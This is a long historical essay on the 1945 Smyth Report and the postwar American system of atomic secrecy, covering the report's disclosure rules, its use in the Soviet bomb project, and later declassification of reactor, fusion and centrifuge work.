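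The rule affected the chapter on Los Alamos more directly. Wellerstein describes the published chapter as a brief administrative history followed by a very basic discussion of the design problem, with a timeline that more or less stops in April 1943. Nearly all of the laboratory's work on the weapon took place between then and the first test, twenty-seven months later. The chapter does include some quite specific details about equipment. Smyth reports that Harvard sent a cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and Wisconsin sent two accelerators of another type. Workers laid the lower pole piece of the cyclotron's magnet on 14 April 1943, and the physicists ran their first experiment in early July. The reviewers had no reason to cut these details, because a rival could not use them to design a bomb.

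Wellerstein concludes that the Smyth Report omits more than it reveals. People still dispute whether such gaps make it misleading. After an article in Princeton Alumni Weekly called the report a "misinformation coup", the physicist Frank von Hippel replied in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*. His title fairly describes the rule's purpose. Reviewers used the tests to decide whether to include an item, and the tests did not authorise them to print falsehoods. But the tests also did not require them to mark their cuts or keep the parts of the story in proportion. Smyth admits in his preface that secrecy affected the emphasis, but he does not indicate which subjects suffered. Many readers later overrated physics, as anyone would who judged the importance of each science by its number of pages.

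### Consistency and judgement

The rule's main achievement was to make people give reasons. In April Smyth had only Groves's opinions to work with, and he expected to settle the difficult passages in conversation. From May he and Tolman's team could ask which condition a disputed sentence met. If two of them disagreed, they could find out whether the dispute was about the sentence's usefulness, what foreign scientists knew, or what a college laboratory could do. The tests also applied equally to everyone's work, which gave Groves some answer to a scientist who complained that the censor had favoured another group.

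A reviewer still had to decide what counted as a "reasonable" understanding, a "competent" scientist or a "real" bearing on bombs. Even Test III(B), which included numbers, required a guess about a hypothetical experiment. The rule worked as well as it did largely because physicists who knew both the secret work and the open literature applied it. An official without that background could have followed the wording exactly and still misjudged many cases.

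The May rule also did not let reviewers accept a small risk for the sake of public understanding, although Smyth later described the choice as a balance between the two. An item had to be useful enough to qualify, but being more useful than that did not improve its chances, and an item that failed both Test II and Test III stayed out however much the public might need it. This made the rule easier to apply and harder for Smyth or anyone else to argue around.

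### Testing items one at a time

Every condition in the rule concerns a single item. Reviewers had to ask whether "it" was known or "it" could be discovered, but not what a reader could learn by combining several permitted items. Groves gave no reason for this in the rule, but his reasons may have been practical. The three physicists reviewing the text could not have checked every combination by their July deadline, since even 200 items, about one per page, would have made 19,900 pairs alone.

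Another reason for the rule was the book's second purpose, which was to show former workers what they could talk about. Most of them knew only their own part of the project. A chemist could look up whether his process was in the book, but he could not have judged whether it became dangerous when combined with facts from another site, because the security system had kept those facts from him.

This approach could miss what facts revealed in combination, as it did with isotope separation. Each process in the book rested on a principle that scientists had understood before 1940, so a description of the principle passed Test II by itself. But before the war, nobody outside the project could know which processes an industrial country would find worth building. The book has a chapter each on gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and readers knew that the project had succeeded. Together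 these facts suggested where another government might spend its money, a harder question than how either process worked in principle.

Test II(B) covered what scientists could deduce from existing knowledge once they learned that the project had succeeded, but it treated that knowledge as fixed. Once the book came out, every competent scientist could know its contents and deduce more from them. If the reviewers had then applied the same rule again, some items that had failed in July would have passed, and printing those would have made still others deducible. Groves's ban on saying anything beyond the text limited this effect among Americans who had worked on the project, but it could not stop outsiders from reasoning further.

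In a letter to *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, a reader whose father, Bernard Goodman, was a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania describes how physicists there wanted to understand the details behind the Smyth Report. They had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb. Led by William Stephens, an assistant professor, they held seminars, turned their notes into a book called *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*, and submitted it for publication in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948. Nobody formally censored the book, but the physicists agreed to drop their discussion of a weapon-design topic that was then among the Manhattan Project's most sensitive secrets.

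This group was close to the one Groves had described in Test III(B), a small number of university scientists, most of them probably junior, and it reached a forbidden subject within about sixteen months of the report's release. The comparison is imperfect because the group may have picked up ideas from sources other than Smyth, and because discussing a design idea takes much less work than making it function. The group also started with the report, whereas the reviewers in 1945 had to estimate what such a group could find without it.

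## What readers learned from the text and from its gaps

Stimson had feared Soviet readers, and their government quickly commissioned a Russian translation, which was in type by mid-November 1945, about two months after the Princeton edition reached American bookshops. The State Railway Transportation Publishing House published about 30,000 copies on 30 January 1946, and many went to scientists and engineers working on the Soviet bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes several times when they hit an obstacle and consulted the book to see how the Americans had dealt with it.

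Readers would often have found only part of an answer, since Tolman's team had kept the principles of the industrial processes and cut the details of the equipment. Wellerstein's example is the chapter on gaseous diffusion, which looks detailed to an untrained reader but stays close to first principles and barely hints at one of the main practical difficulties. An engineer already struggling with that difficulty could learn from the hint that the Americans had faced it too, and could infer from the success of their plant that a solution existed, but would still have to find it.

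Soviet physicists outside the project had more to learn. In *Копенгагенская операция советской разведки*, a memoir that historians first published in 1994, Terletsky (2020) recalled reading the news of Hiroshima in the physics library of Moscow University. A well-known professor reading it beside him smiled and supposed it was disinformation. Terletsky understood the general idea of a chain reaction, but he thought most of the physicists around him did not understand what had happened. For such physicists, the translation was probably the first connected account of the subject.

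A copy also reached a Soviet labour camp, according to a story from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* that Wellerstein retells on his blog, Restricted Data. Solzhenitsyn had the book for two nights in the camp in 1946, and soon afterwards he lectured on it to about ten fellow inmates of a Moscow prison. One of them was the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, an expert on the biological effects of radiation. He had been in prison for a year and knew nothing of the bomb, but by Solzhenitsyn's account he could still supply some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten. Historians treat the *Archipelago* with caution, but a man with the right training could plausibly fill gaps in an incomplete account.

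### Spies and the published book

The leaders of the Soviet project had better sources than the Smyth Report. Zhang (2023), in *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия*, used Russian archival documents to establish when the intelligence services delivered their material. In autumn 1940, intelligence officers received orders to collect material on nuclear weapons. In November 1942 the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who was about to become the project's scientific director, read their reports and concluded that the country was behind Britain and America in every branch of uranium research. News of plutonium arrived at the end of that year. By July 1943 Kurchatov had made both uranium and plutonium bombs research priorities, so he knew of the two routes described in the Smyth Report about two years before Groves released it.

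According to The New York Review of Books, by summer 1945 Kurchatov also had much detailed information about Los Alamos from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked there. Von Hippel names a second Los Alamos spy, Ted Hall. He also notes that the Soviet designers tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb before any of their own designs because they feared execution if the first test failed. Smyth's short chapter on Los Alamos could have contributed very little to that copy.

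Soviet officials had an interest in blurring the difference between the Smyth Report and espionage. In early 1946 Canada disclosed that informants there had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet military attaché's office. Moscow replied, *Time* reported, that the secrets were not very good ones because they were already in published works such as the "well-known pamphlets of the American Smyth". This was false for at least one informant, Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Montreal, who supplied material that could not have come from a book. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the American programme, reports that he handed over laboratory samples of two uranium isotopes.

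Soviet intelligence sometimes went to great trouble to get information that was already on public sale. In November 1945 it sent Terletsky to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked on the American project during the war. Terletsky, who was not a nuclear specialist and needed an interpreter, recited questions he had memorized. The Federation of American Scientists, rebutting a Soviet spymaster's much later claims about the meeting, concluded that Bohr had given Terletsky little more than the Smyth Report, which was already in type in Russian that November.

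Historians cannot isolate what the Smyth Report contributed to the Soviet project, partly because it overlapped with what spies had supplied. The Joint Committee argued that Fuchs had spared the Soviets many mistakes and costly false leads in separating uranium isotopes. The Americans had built three plants, each using a different process, and Fuchs knew the best one well. Readers of the Smyth Report could also learn which processes the Americans had thought worth building. If a Soviet planner got the same information from both sources, historians cannot tell from records of his decision which one he needed.

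The surviving evidence may also exaggerate the book's importance. The historians who edited Terletsky's memoir describe elaborate procedures for rationing intelligence, under which even Kurchatov did not see everything and his subordinates saw less. Scientists could credit ideas they took from the published translation, but colleagues who acted on instructions based on a spy's report may never have known the source to credit it later.

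The Smyth Report and Soviet espionage could also confirm each other. According to The Independent's review of Holloway's history, a former intelligence officer recalled that Lavrenti Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, suspected the spies' reports were a Western trick to make Moscow waste its resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told one adviser. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, but not that the details in the spies' reports were accurate. Soviet scientists could check those details against Smyth's text, and where the two agreed, the text was useful even if it added no new facts.

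### How many months did it save?

No estimate of the time the Smyth Report saved the Soviet Union seems to exist from the period. The closest is the Joint Committee's conclusion in April 1951 that espionage by Fuchs, May and two others had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned through espionage by the end of 1945, their own project would probably have been at least 18 months further on. The figure is a rough judgement, partly because the committee admitted that one of the four, Bruno Pontecorvo, who fled east only in 1950, might have passed on nothing before then.

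Any such estimate depends on when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without help, and American forecasts differed widely. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that Groves gave three different ranges within three months in 1945. In September he told the War Department it would take ten years. In March 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe wrote that any of several determined countries could build a bomb in about five years, as Time recalled after the first Soviet test. According to the CIA, by July 1948 American intelligence put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. Analysts repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

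The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a little over four years after Hiroshima, about a year sooner than Seitz and Bethe had predicted and about six years sooner than Groves had. These differences cannot measure the effect of the Smyth Report, because they also reflect espionage, Soviet effort and forecasting errors. More importantly, all three men made their forecasts after the report came out, so they should already have allowed for whatever it revealed.

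The timing of Soviet progress does not show how much the Smyth Report helped either, because several things changed at once in August 1945. Money had been scarce earlier in the decade, but after Nagasaki Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). If the programme moved faster in 1946, it could have been because of the new money, the spies, the report, or the knowledge that an atomic bomb could be built.

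The Smyth Report's most distinctive use was probably in training. A bomb project needs thousands of engineers and technicians, and the Soviet leadership could give all of them the report, but would not show them its intelligence files. Von Hippel judges that countries interested in nuclear weapons found the report "pedagogically useful" but had to fill in the details themselves. Any months it saved through training would have been spread over many workshops and laboratories, making them hard for American analysts or later historians to count.

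### The deleted sentence

The August 1945 printing includes a paragraph on how a reactor changes as it runs. Fission produces new kinds of nuclei, some of which hinder the chain reaction, an effect Smyth called poisoning. At the end of the paragraph, he wrote that, despite a great deal of preliminary study, an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (reactors), and that he would return to the subject. Smyth later listed this effect among the secrets withheld from the book, so the censors had presumably removed the fuller passage but missed the pointer to it.

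Groves considered the remark a borderline case while Smyth was writing, according to Wellerstein's Restricted Data, but it went in. By September Groves had changed his mind, and the Princeton edition omitted the sentence, which revealed that the effect had been serious enough to threaten the whole plant. The rest of the paragraph stayed, including the word "poisoning" and the admission that nobody could at first predict how serious the effect would be.

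In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian edition. Its translators said they had worked mainly from the Princeton text, and details in the translation support this, but it also contains the deleted sentence, word for word. Kramish reported this in a letter of 18 September, which Wellerstein found among Tolman's papers. Kramish concluded that at least one technically trained person in the Soviet Union had studied the book in great detail, and had very probably noticed the references that Americans had hoped "maybe they won't notice". The government had to assume that the Soviet Union knew about the trouble at Hanford.

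Kramish was surely right that the translators had worked carefully from more than one version, but it is less certain that the deletion alerted them. One of Wellerstein's readers found the sentence in his copies of the British government's 1945 edition and a 1947 American government reprint, so the August printing was not the only possible source. The translators may also have started from the August text and used the Princeton edition to revise their translation, and could have kept the sentence without realising that anyone had removed it. But most of the differences between the American versions were trivial, such as scientists' full names in place of initials, so anyone who compared the two line by line would have found the missing remark about a near-failure at Hanford hard to overlook.

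The warning reached the Soviet Union in time to be useful. The Russian edition came out in January 1946, and according to the editors of Terletsky's memoir, workers began to assemble the first Soviet reactor only that November. Here too, spies may have supplied the information earlier. The Joint Committee pointed out that May had visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems the Americans had overcome in building the Hanford reactors.

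Wellerstein draws a common principle of secrecy from the episode, that people who are seen trying to hide something draw attention to it. This applies especially to cuts made after publication. When Tolman's team cut a passage in July 1945, outsiders had no earlier version to compare with the result, but by September they had the August text. Comparing the two versions revealed the sentence Groves had removed, which a reader of the August text alone would have had to recognise as important among two hundred pages. Smyth's preface, by contrast, warns generally that material was omitted but gives no clue to where.

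Deleting a sentence from a later printing hides it only from readers who never see the earlier text, and a foreign government with an embassy in Washington was unlikely to be one of them. The number of copies Groves would have had to recover is also unclear. The usual figure for the August printing is a thousand, but the collector Michael Zinman, in a letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly, reports that Kramish told him of three runs of 2,000 each. Groves had also allowed anyone to reproduce the text, which made it nearly impossible to correct every edition, as the British and American government printings show. He would probably have done better to leave the sentence in. The next best option was to rewrite the text so thoroughly that one more change would attract no attention.

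### Did the book give away too much?

In 1947 Lewis Strauss called the publication "a serious breach of security". He was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American programme from the army. Dwight Eisenhower also thought the report had revealed too much, and in late 1952, shortly before he became president, he gave the exact locations of the production plants as an example. The example was weak, because the War Department had announced the sites before the report came out.

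Groves was willing to publish which methods of making bomb material had worked, and roughly how, because he thought foreigners could easily gather this from the newspapers. Some people made a better criticism at the time, as Wellerstein notes in Restricted Data. They argued that this general picture was the real guide to a bomb, and that anyone who started with the right methods would work out the details.

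Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, agreed with the critics about the book's value. He considered its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because nothing helps a large research programme more than knowing beforehand which approaches can succeed and which cannot, even if that knowledge covers only basic principles. His opinion deserves weight because France had to build up its own programme. His point applies better to countries without good spies than to the Soviet Union, which already knew a great deal. Decades later, Iraq used other documents that the Americans had released.

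Yet Goldschmidt thought publication had been wise on balance. He believed complete silence about the new weapon would have left the public hungry for information, which would have led to leaks and careless disclosures. Chadwick had been alarmed at first but came to accept much the same argument. Von Hippel thinks the government could not have kept the basic science or the outlines of the big industrial projects secret in any case.

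Groves wrote that the book had served its purpose excellently by giving accurate information to Americans hungry for news in the days after Nagasaki. He may well have been right, but that does not answer Strauss's question about what foreign governments had gained. Groves was also defending a decision he had pressed on a reluctant Secretary of War.

The disagreement is about what would have happened without the book. If half a million former workers had kept quiet, publication did the United States some harm and protected little. If many of them had talked, foreign governments could have collected the same general picture from the press, along with details that Tolman's team had kept out. Goldschmidt's position seems the most reasonable because he accepts that the book helped other countries but also considers the harm silence would have done. But his argument depends on leaks that never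 had the chance to happen, so nobody can show that he was right.

### The book at home

Princeton's first printing of 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The book then spent about three months on the *New York Times* best-seller list, and Princeton had sold nearly 127,000 copies by the time it went out of print in 1973. At Oak Ridge, an employee welfare organisation sold 8,000 copies, about one for every ten residents. These buyers had a practical reason to own the book because it showed them what they could now say about their own work.

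Some readers studied the report closely but lacked the background it assumed. Many wrote in to say that "photon", a particle of light, was a misprint for "proton". The original was correct, but the publisher received so many of these reports that it reworded the paragraph. Smyth had expected such misunderstandings, so he had addressed the book to scientists and engineers.

The Smyth Report gave the public a slanted account of the bomb project, as Rebecca Press Schwartz argued in her 2008 dissertation. She argued that it focuses on physics and physicists, with little on the thousands of chemists, metallurgists and engineers without whom there would have been no bomb. In a passage that Wellerstein quotes, she attributes this emphasis to Smyth's own idea of what made science interesting and to the official judgement that basic physics was safer to release than chemistry or engineering. She also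 argued that later historians and popular writers followed Smyth's emphasis, so that a security decision of 1945 still affects how people imagine the project. The philosopher Robert Crease similarly thinks that Einstein's equation E = mc² became an emblem of atomic weapons more through the Smyth Report than through any other document.

Staff numbers at Los Alamos show how misleading the report's emphasis on physics was. According to figures that Wellerstein cites, in August 1944 the divisions explicitly devoted to physics had about 20 per cent of the laboratory's personnel, while chemistry had 22 per cent and engineering and ordnance had 28 per cent. These are rough proxies, because many divisions mixed disciplines. But Los Alamos was the laboratory most closely associated with physicists, and their share of the staff was presumably much smaller at the production plants.

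Wellerstein accepts the thesis but gives more weight than most of its readers to the physicists' professional self-interest. Oppenheimer, Compton, Tolman and most of the other scientific leaders were physicists, and so was Smyth. They regarded fission as central, and in one sense they were right, since fission distinguishes an atomic bomb from every earlier weapon. If Wellerstein is right, an uncensored report would also have favoured physics, though less strongly. Smyth's uncut drafts could help test this, because any material on chemistry that is in the drafts but not in the book must have been cut during editing.

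The report's influence on later writers is harder to measure. Einstein was famous long before 1945, and Oppenheimer would have attracted attention whatever Smyth had written. But the report had a great advantage over any rival because the fuller official account was secret. In the years after the war, chemists, metallurgists, physicists and administrators from the project wrote a 35-volume history covering every aspect of the work. The government released most of it only in the 1960s and 1970s, after people had been repeating Smyth's version for a generation.

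### The chemical-weapons claim

In her April 2017 *Atlantic* article, the historian of science Jimena Canales rejected both of Press Schwartz's explanations and blamed the missing chemistry on a fear of comparisons with poison gas. According to Wellerstein's reply, she pointed out that Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical warfare in the First World War, and that people in the project had several times discussed radioactive materials as poisons. She also noted that some of the Chicago scientists had argued against using the bomb, partly because others might see it as similar to prohibited weapons.

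Wellerstein does not dispute these facts, but he finds nothing that connects them to the writing or editing of the report. This absence is good evidence against a connection because the record is unusually full, with many early drafts and a long correspondence about what to include, and officials generally wrote down their worries. He draws a comparison with the first American patent secrecy laws, from the end of the First World War. Historians can show that the submarine influenced those laws because congressmen discussed it at length in closed hearings. Nobody has found a similar discussion of gas in the Smyth Report's papers.

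The dates also count against her argument. Officials did come to fear a comparison with gas, and Groves tried hard to suppress or deny the Japanese accounts of radiation sickness. But those accounts, which surprised the project's leaders, reached the American press more than three weeks after the text was final. The only relevant event before Truman approved publication was the newspaper story of 8 August about lasting contamination at Hiroshima. It may explain the added sentences about fallout, but not the emphasis on physics, which was already in the text.

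The recorded motives, security and the physicists' view of their own subject, are enough to explain the report's slant. A defender of Canales could answer that people do not always record their motives. Groves himself complained that historians were too preoccupied with pieces of paper, and Wellerstein concedes that documents have limits. But an unrecorded motive is worth assuming only if the recorded ones leave something unexplained. After seeing Wellerstein's reply, Canales wrote that she was even more convinced of her thesis and declined to add anything further.

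## From one report to a standing system, 1945 to the 1980s

Former workers could discuss the contents of the Smyth Report, but most of their own research was not in it. Scientists who returned to universities could not publish several years of results, and companies that had built the plants could not freely use what they had learned. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993) describes "an avalanche of requests" to release wartime work. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who became one of the first reviewers, wrote in *Physics Today* in 1950 that restricting everyone to the contents of the report would have been neither desirable nor feasible.

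### The Tolman Committee

On 2 November 1945 Groves appointed a Committee on Declassification with Tolman as chairman. The other members were Arthur Compton, who had led the work on plutonium; Oppenheimer, who had led the weapon laboratory; Ernest Lawrence, who had led the electromagnetic separation of uranium; Harold Urey, who had directed the other separation methods; Frank Spedding, who had directed the preparation of uranium metal; and Robert Bacher, an expert on the weapons. Quist doubts that any later classification committee has had as much expertise. All the members except Compton met in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November, and the committee sent Groves its first report on 17 November. In December it heard from twelve of the project's industrial contractors, and it added further recommendations in January and June 1946.

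The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. It accepted that close control might be sensible if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that "this would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. Manley thought the members held this view because they had spent the war filling gaps in basic knowledge under great pressure.

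They drew up eight reasons for releasing an item and three for withholding it. An item could be released, for example, because it would advance civilian or military science or technology, or because outsiders already knew it or could easily find it. The reasons for withholding it were harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to the government's patents. Reviewers were to weigh the reasons on each side against each other. This was a change from Groves's rule for the Smyth Report, under which great usefulness could not make up for even a small risk.

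The committee also rejected two criteria. It would not treat unfair credit as a reason for secrecy, and it would not release information merely because nobody could keep it secret. The second criterion seems sensible, and Quist does not record why the committee rejected it. One possible reason is that reviewers can check what outsiders already know but can only guess whether a secret will get out.

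The committee then sorted the project's subjects into three classes by when the government should release them. The examples come from Manley's article.

| Class | When to release | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | At once | Fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, most instruments, medical research |
| II | When estimates of the likelihood of war allow it | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, theory and operation of the production plants |
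| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design, production figures, stockpiles |

The committee set no dates. It tied the release of Classes II and III to world conditions, so somebody had to judge when those conditions had changed. Project officials could do this for Class II, but Class III raised questions of national policy. The committee put stockpile figures in Class III, for example, to leave their disclosure to the President and Congress. It did not explain how the President and Congress were to take up the matter, and Manley found the procedure still obscure in 1950. When Senator Brien McMahon proposed a discussion of whether to publish the size of the stockpile, a remark from the President quickly ended it.

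The committee put most of the chemistry, metallurgy and physics of the project's special materials in Class I, including much that Groves had kept out of the Smyth Report, but held back their technology and most of their nuclear properties. Manley reports that even after this decision, some reviewers repeated the old argument about scarce materials and saw no point in publishing facts about plutonium, since outsiders had none. Others replied that a chemist elsewhere might combine those facts with his own knowledge of other elements and discover something useful to everyone.

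### The 1946 guide

Groves approved the recommendations on 12 March 1946 after clearing them with Truman, and the first declassification guide is dated 30 March. The guide was secret because a full list of sensitive subjects would have given a good picture of the project. Officials therefore issued six versions and gave each reviewer only those he needed. Scientists outside the system could see which papers had been released, but not the rule used to withhold the others.

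From the spring of 1946, a document went first to the director responsible for that part of the project. If he thought it could be released, he sent it to a "responsible reviewer", a scientist who knew the subject and checked the text against the guide. If the two agreed, an army declassification officer at Oak Ridge made the final decision. If they disagreed, one of four senior reviewers settled the matter. Manley, the senior reviewer for weapons, also had his own papers under review.

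At first the army refused to release anything that the guide did not specifically list as releasable. Manley complained to Colonel Nichols in July 1946. He argued that a guide could either cover every possible point, like a body of law, so that its users needed no scientific background, or help competent people apply their judgement consistently. The army gave way within two weeks. Soon afterwards the four senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to do so for even a year or two did not serve the national welfare.

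These reviewers also faced the problem of combined facts, which Groves's rule had not covered. When project scientists prepared their many-volume technical history, some people objected that a compilation would do more damage than the same facts scattered through journals. Manley was sceptical, since any active rival could make his own compilation. Reviewers argued about harmless facts that might each be one step towards a secret, and about how wide a "buffer area" to keep around the secret. Manley gives no general answer, and admits that the width depended on who was judging.

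Reviewing every paper separately was slow, and the committee had suggested in January 1946 that some whole fields could be opened. The government did not do this until September 1948, a delay Manley blamed on a "postwar fear psychosis" about anything connected with the atom. Laboratory directors could then release reports in listed fields without sending them for review. In 1949 about 60 per cent of the 1,250 papers released from the programme came out this way.

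### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave atomic secrecy a basis in law. Under the Act, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947. To preserve the American monopoly of the bomb, Congress created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable materials, and their use to produce power. The only exception was data that the Commission had decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

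The Act does not state that Restricted Data is classified. *Declassifying Classified Information* explains that the data's secrecy follows from the controls the Act imposes. Because the definition begins with "all data", a new fact falls under those controls as soon as someone discovers it. If a chemist at Hanford found a better way to purify plutonium, her result was secret before she wrote it down, without any official reviewing it. This is why people call such information "born classified". The definition does not mention who made the discovery, so the government could also apply it to private citizens, as it did in a 1979 court case.

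The burden therefore fell on anyone who wanted to publish. The five commissioners had to approve each release, and information stayed secret if they did nothing. The standard was also very hard to meet, because almost any technical fact might help an enemy in some way. The Commission's second director of classification admitted that it was difficult to conclude that a release would do no harm at all.

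In practice the Commission was somewhat more generous than this wording required. By 1950 it kept weapons information secret, released basic science unless it was directly related to weapons, and refused to exchange industrial information with other countries. For everything else it asked whether release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. Information that was very useful at home and slightly useful abroad could pass this test, though a strict reader of the Act would have withheld it. Smyth was one of the five commissioners at the time, and according to *Declassifying Classified Information* he seems to have taken a particular interest in these questions.

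Congress rewrote the law in 1954, as part of President Eisenhower's plan to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The new Act, which took effect on 30 August, instructed the Commission to determine from time to time what it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to release it. Officials could now accept some risk for a good reason. But Restricted Data was still born classified, and Congress did not define how much risk was undue.

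The 1954 Act also let the Commission and the Department of Defense move information about the military use of weapons into a separate category, called Formerly Restricted Data, so that officers could handle it under ordinary military clearances. Despite the name, the information is still secret.

### Two systems of secrecy

Most other American secrets are National Security Information, which officials classify under a presidential order. The table compares the two systems as they stood in 1992, when contractors wrote the Classification Policy Study for the Department of Energy, the Commission's eventual successor.

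| | Restricted Data | National Security Information |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Presidential order, which a later president can replace |
| Start of secrecy | When the information comes into existence | Usually when an authorised official classifies it |
| Grounds | It fits the legal definition | It falls in a listed category and its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security |
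| Privately produced information | Covered | Not covered |
| Release | A designated senior official finds no undue risk | The original classifier or another authorised official removes the classification |

The main difference is that facts about bomb design are secret by default, while facts about troop movements are normally open unless someone classifies them. There is a reasonable case for the stricter rule, since most military plans go out of date and a working method for making a bomb does not. The study concluded that the Restricted Data system was better suited to protecting scientific and technical information over the long term, but less flexible because changing its structure required Congress.

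Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, the presidential order banned the use of classification to hide violations of law or administrative error. Early practice shows why this mattered. In 1947 and 1948, according to Quist, Commission officials told their classification staff not to release documents about experiments that had exposed people to radiation. Their stated reasons included public opinion, possible lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment". None of these was a danger to national security, but because secrecy was the default, documents could be withheld for improper reasons for decades without anyone having to defend the decision.

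### From policy to document

As the programme grew, the guide of 1946 became a hierarchy of guides. Senior officials set overall policy in a policy guide. Staff used it to write a guide for each programme, listing topics and how secret each was. Laboratories and plants then wrote local guides for their own work. The Commission had issued about 25 local guides by the end of 1958. By 1995 there were about 800, as well as some 50 at headquarters, according to letters printed with the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997).

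An engineer's report on corrosion in a reactor might mention a coolant, an alloy and an output figure. A reviewer looked up each in the guide. If the first two were open and the third was secret, he had to withhold the report or remove the figure, even if he thought the figure harmless. He could recommend a change to the guide, but only higher officials could make it. A second reviewer normally repeated the check before release. The guide helped many reviewers in different places reach similar decisions, but an outdated entry could keep thousands of documents secret.

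General articles were the most likely to give citizens the understanding that Smyth had wanted for them, but they were harder to clear than technical papers and faced more reviewers. Manley described what might happen to an article on atomic policy by a project employee who had carefully avoided every secret. After the classification office approved the facts, the intelligence, legal and public information offices and as many as six divisions might comment. The commissioners could consult three outside committees, and the Defense and State Departments might add their views. If disagreement remained, the article could reach the President, "if it has not expired along the route". Manley had invented this worst case, but he insisted that the review route existed.

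### Reactors and fusion

Basic science came out first. The department later claimed that it had released all of it by 1953, the year before the law was relaxed. The Commission had already made releasing basic science a principle. Scientists in other countries could discover the same facts, so keeping them secret had little benefit.

Declassifying information on civil reactors took more pressure, which came from both industry and foreign policy. Companies could not use secret reports to build power stations, and Eisenhower had told the United Nations in December 1953 that atomic energy should serve peaceful purposes. The United States had shared much of the information with Britain and Canada since the war, so classification officials from the three countries met at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, in October 1954 to agree on what to release. The Commission then reviewed about 11,000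 documents in connection with a United Nations conference on peaceful uses, held in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955.

In a separate review between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers went through 30,773 secret reports of possible commercial value. They released 10,916 and lowered another 8,574 to Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy. Company staff could read Confidential material under a new Commission clearance that required only a limited background check. The review therefore staged release by reader, opening some reports to everyone and others to engineers with a business need, while more than a third remained Secret.

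A second large review in 1957 covered another 18,677 documents and released nearly half of them. By 1959, according to the department's figures, all information about civil nuclear power was open. The government withheld much about the navy's reactors and details of the reactors that made bomb material. Civil and military work could not be separated cleanly because both used much of the same chemistry. In January 1960 the Commission declassified nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium. Industry wanted this technology for power reactors, but, as Quist points out, it could also be used to separate plutonium for weapons.

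Research on controlled fusion followed in 1958. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, and researchers hoped to use it in power stations. The Commission disclosed its work in stages. In August 1955 it announced that it had been working on the subject since 1951, but it did not release the research. In January 1958 the United States and Britain approved a joint guide for declassifying it. On 30 August, two days before a second Geneva conference began, they announced that they were opening all their research on controlled fusion. The conference took place in September 1958, though Quist dates both it and the announcement to 1957.

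He does not explain the decision. The conference was an obvious occasion for it, as the first had been for reactors. Another likely reason is that secrecy protected less than before, since Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, had lectured openly at Harwell on Soviet fusion experiments in April 1956. The release did not cover hydrogen bombs. Inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other beams act on a tiny amount of fuel, still included Restricted Data in 1992.

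### The gas centrifuge

While the Commission was declassifying plutonium technology, it was trying to restrict research on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gaseous form to separate its isotopes. The Manhattan Project had dropped the method because its machines kept breaking down, but researchers in Europe improved it after the war, and much of their work was public. William Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015) traces the American response through declassified documents.

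In 1959 Charles Marshall, the Commission's director of classification, argued that the design had to be secret because the process used so little energy, according to a summary in the University of Maryland's digital archive. An unfriendly country could use it to produce material for weapons. According to a contractor's study in February 1960, a small plant would be fairly cheap and easy to hide, and even a country with little industry might succeed in about eight years if a more advanced country helped.

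American law could not solve this problem, because some of the best work was in West Germany and the Netherlands, where the Restricted Data rules did not apply. The United States had to persuade both governments, and Britain's, to impose their own secrecy. The Germans worried that secret research would look like a weapons programme, which they had promised not to have. British experts pointed out that a country could use what was already public to build inefficient machines that would still produce bomb material. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, doubted that anyone could put the secret "under control", but thought it was worth trying.

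In 1960 and 1961, the four governments informally agreed to classify the latest centrifuge work and later developments. They had wanted to keep the talks confidential, but details leaked to a trade publication and then to the front page of the *New York Times* in October 1960. Burr notes that the coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. The attempt at secrecy had drawn attention to the technology, just as Groves's deletion of a sentence from the Smyth Report had drawn attention to what he removed.

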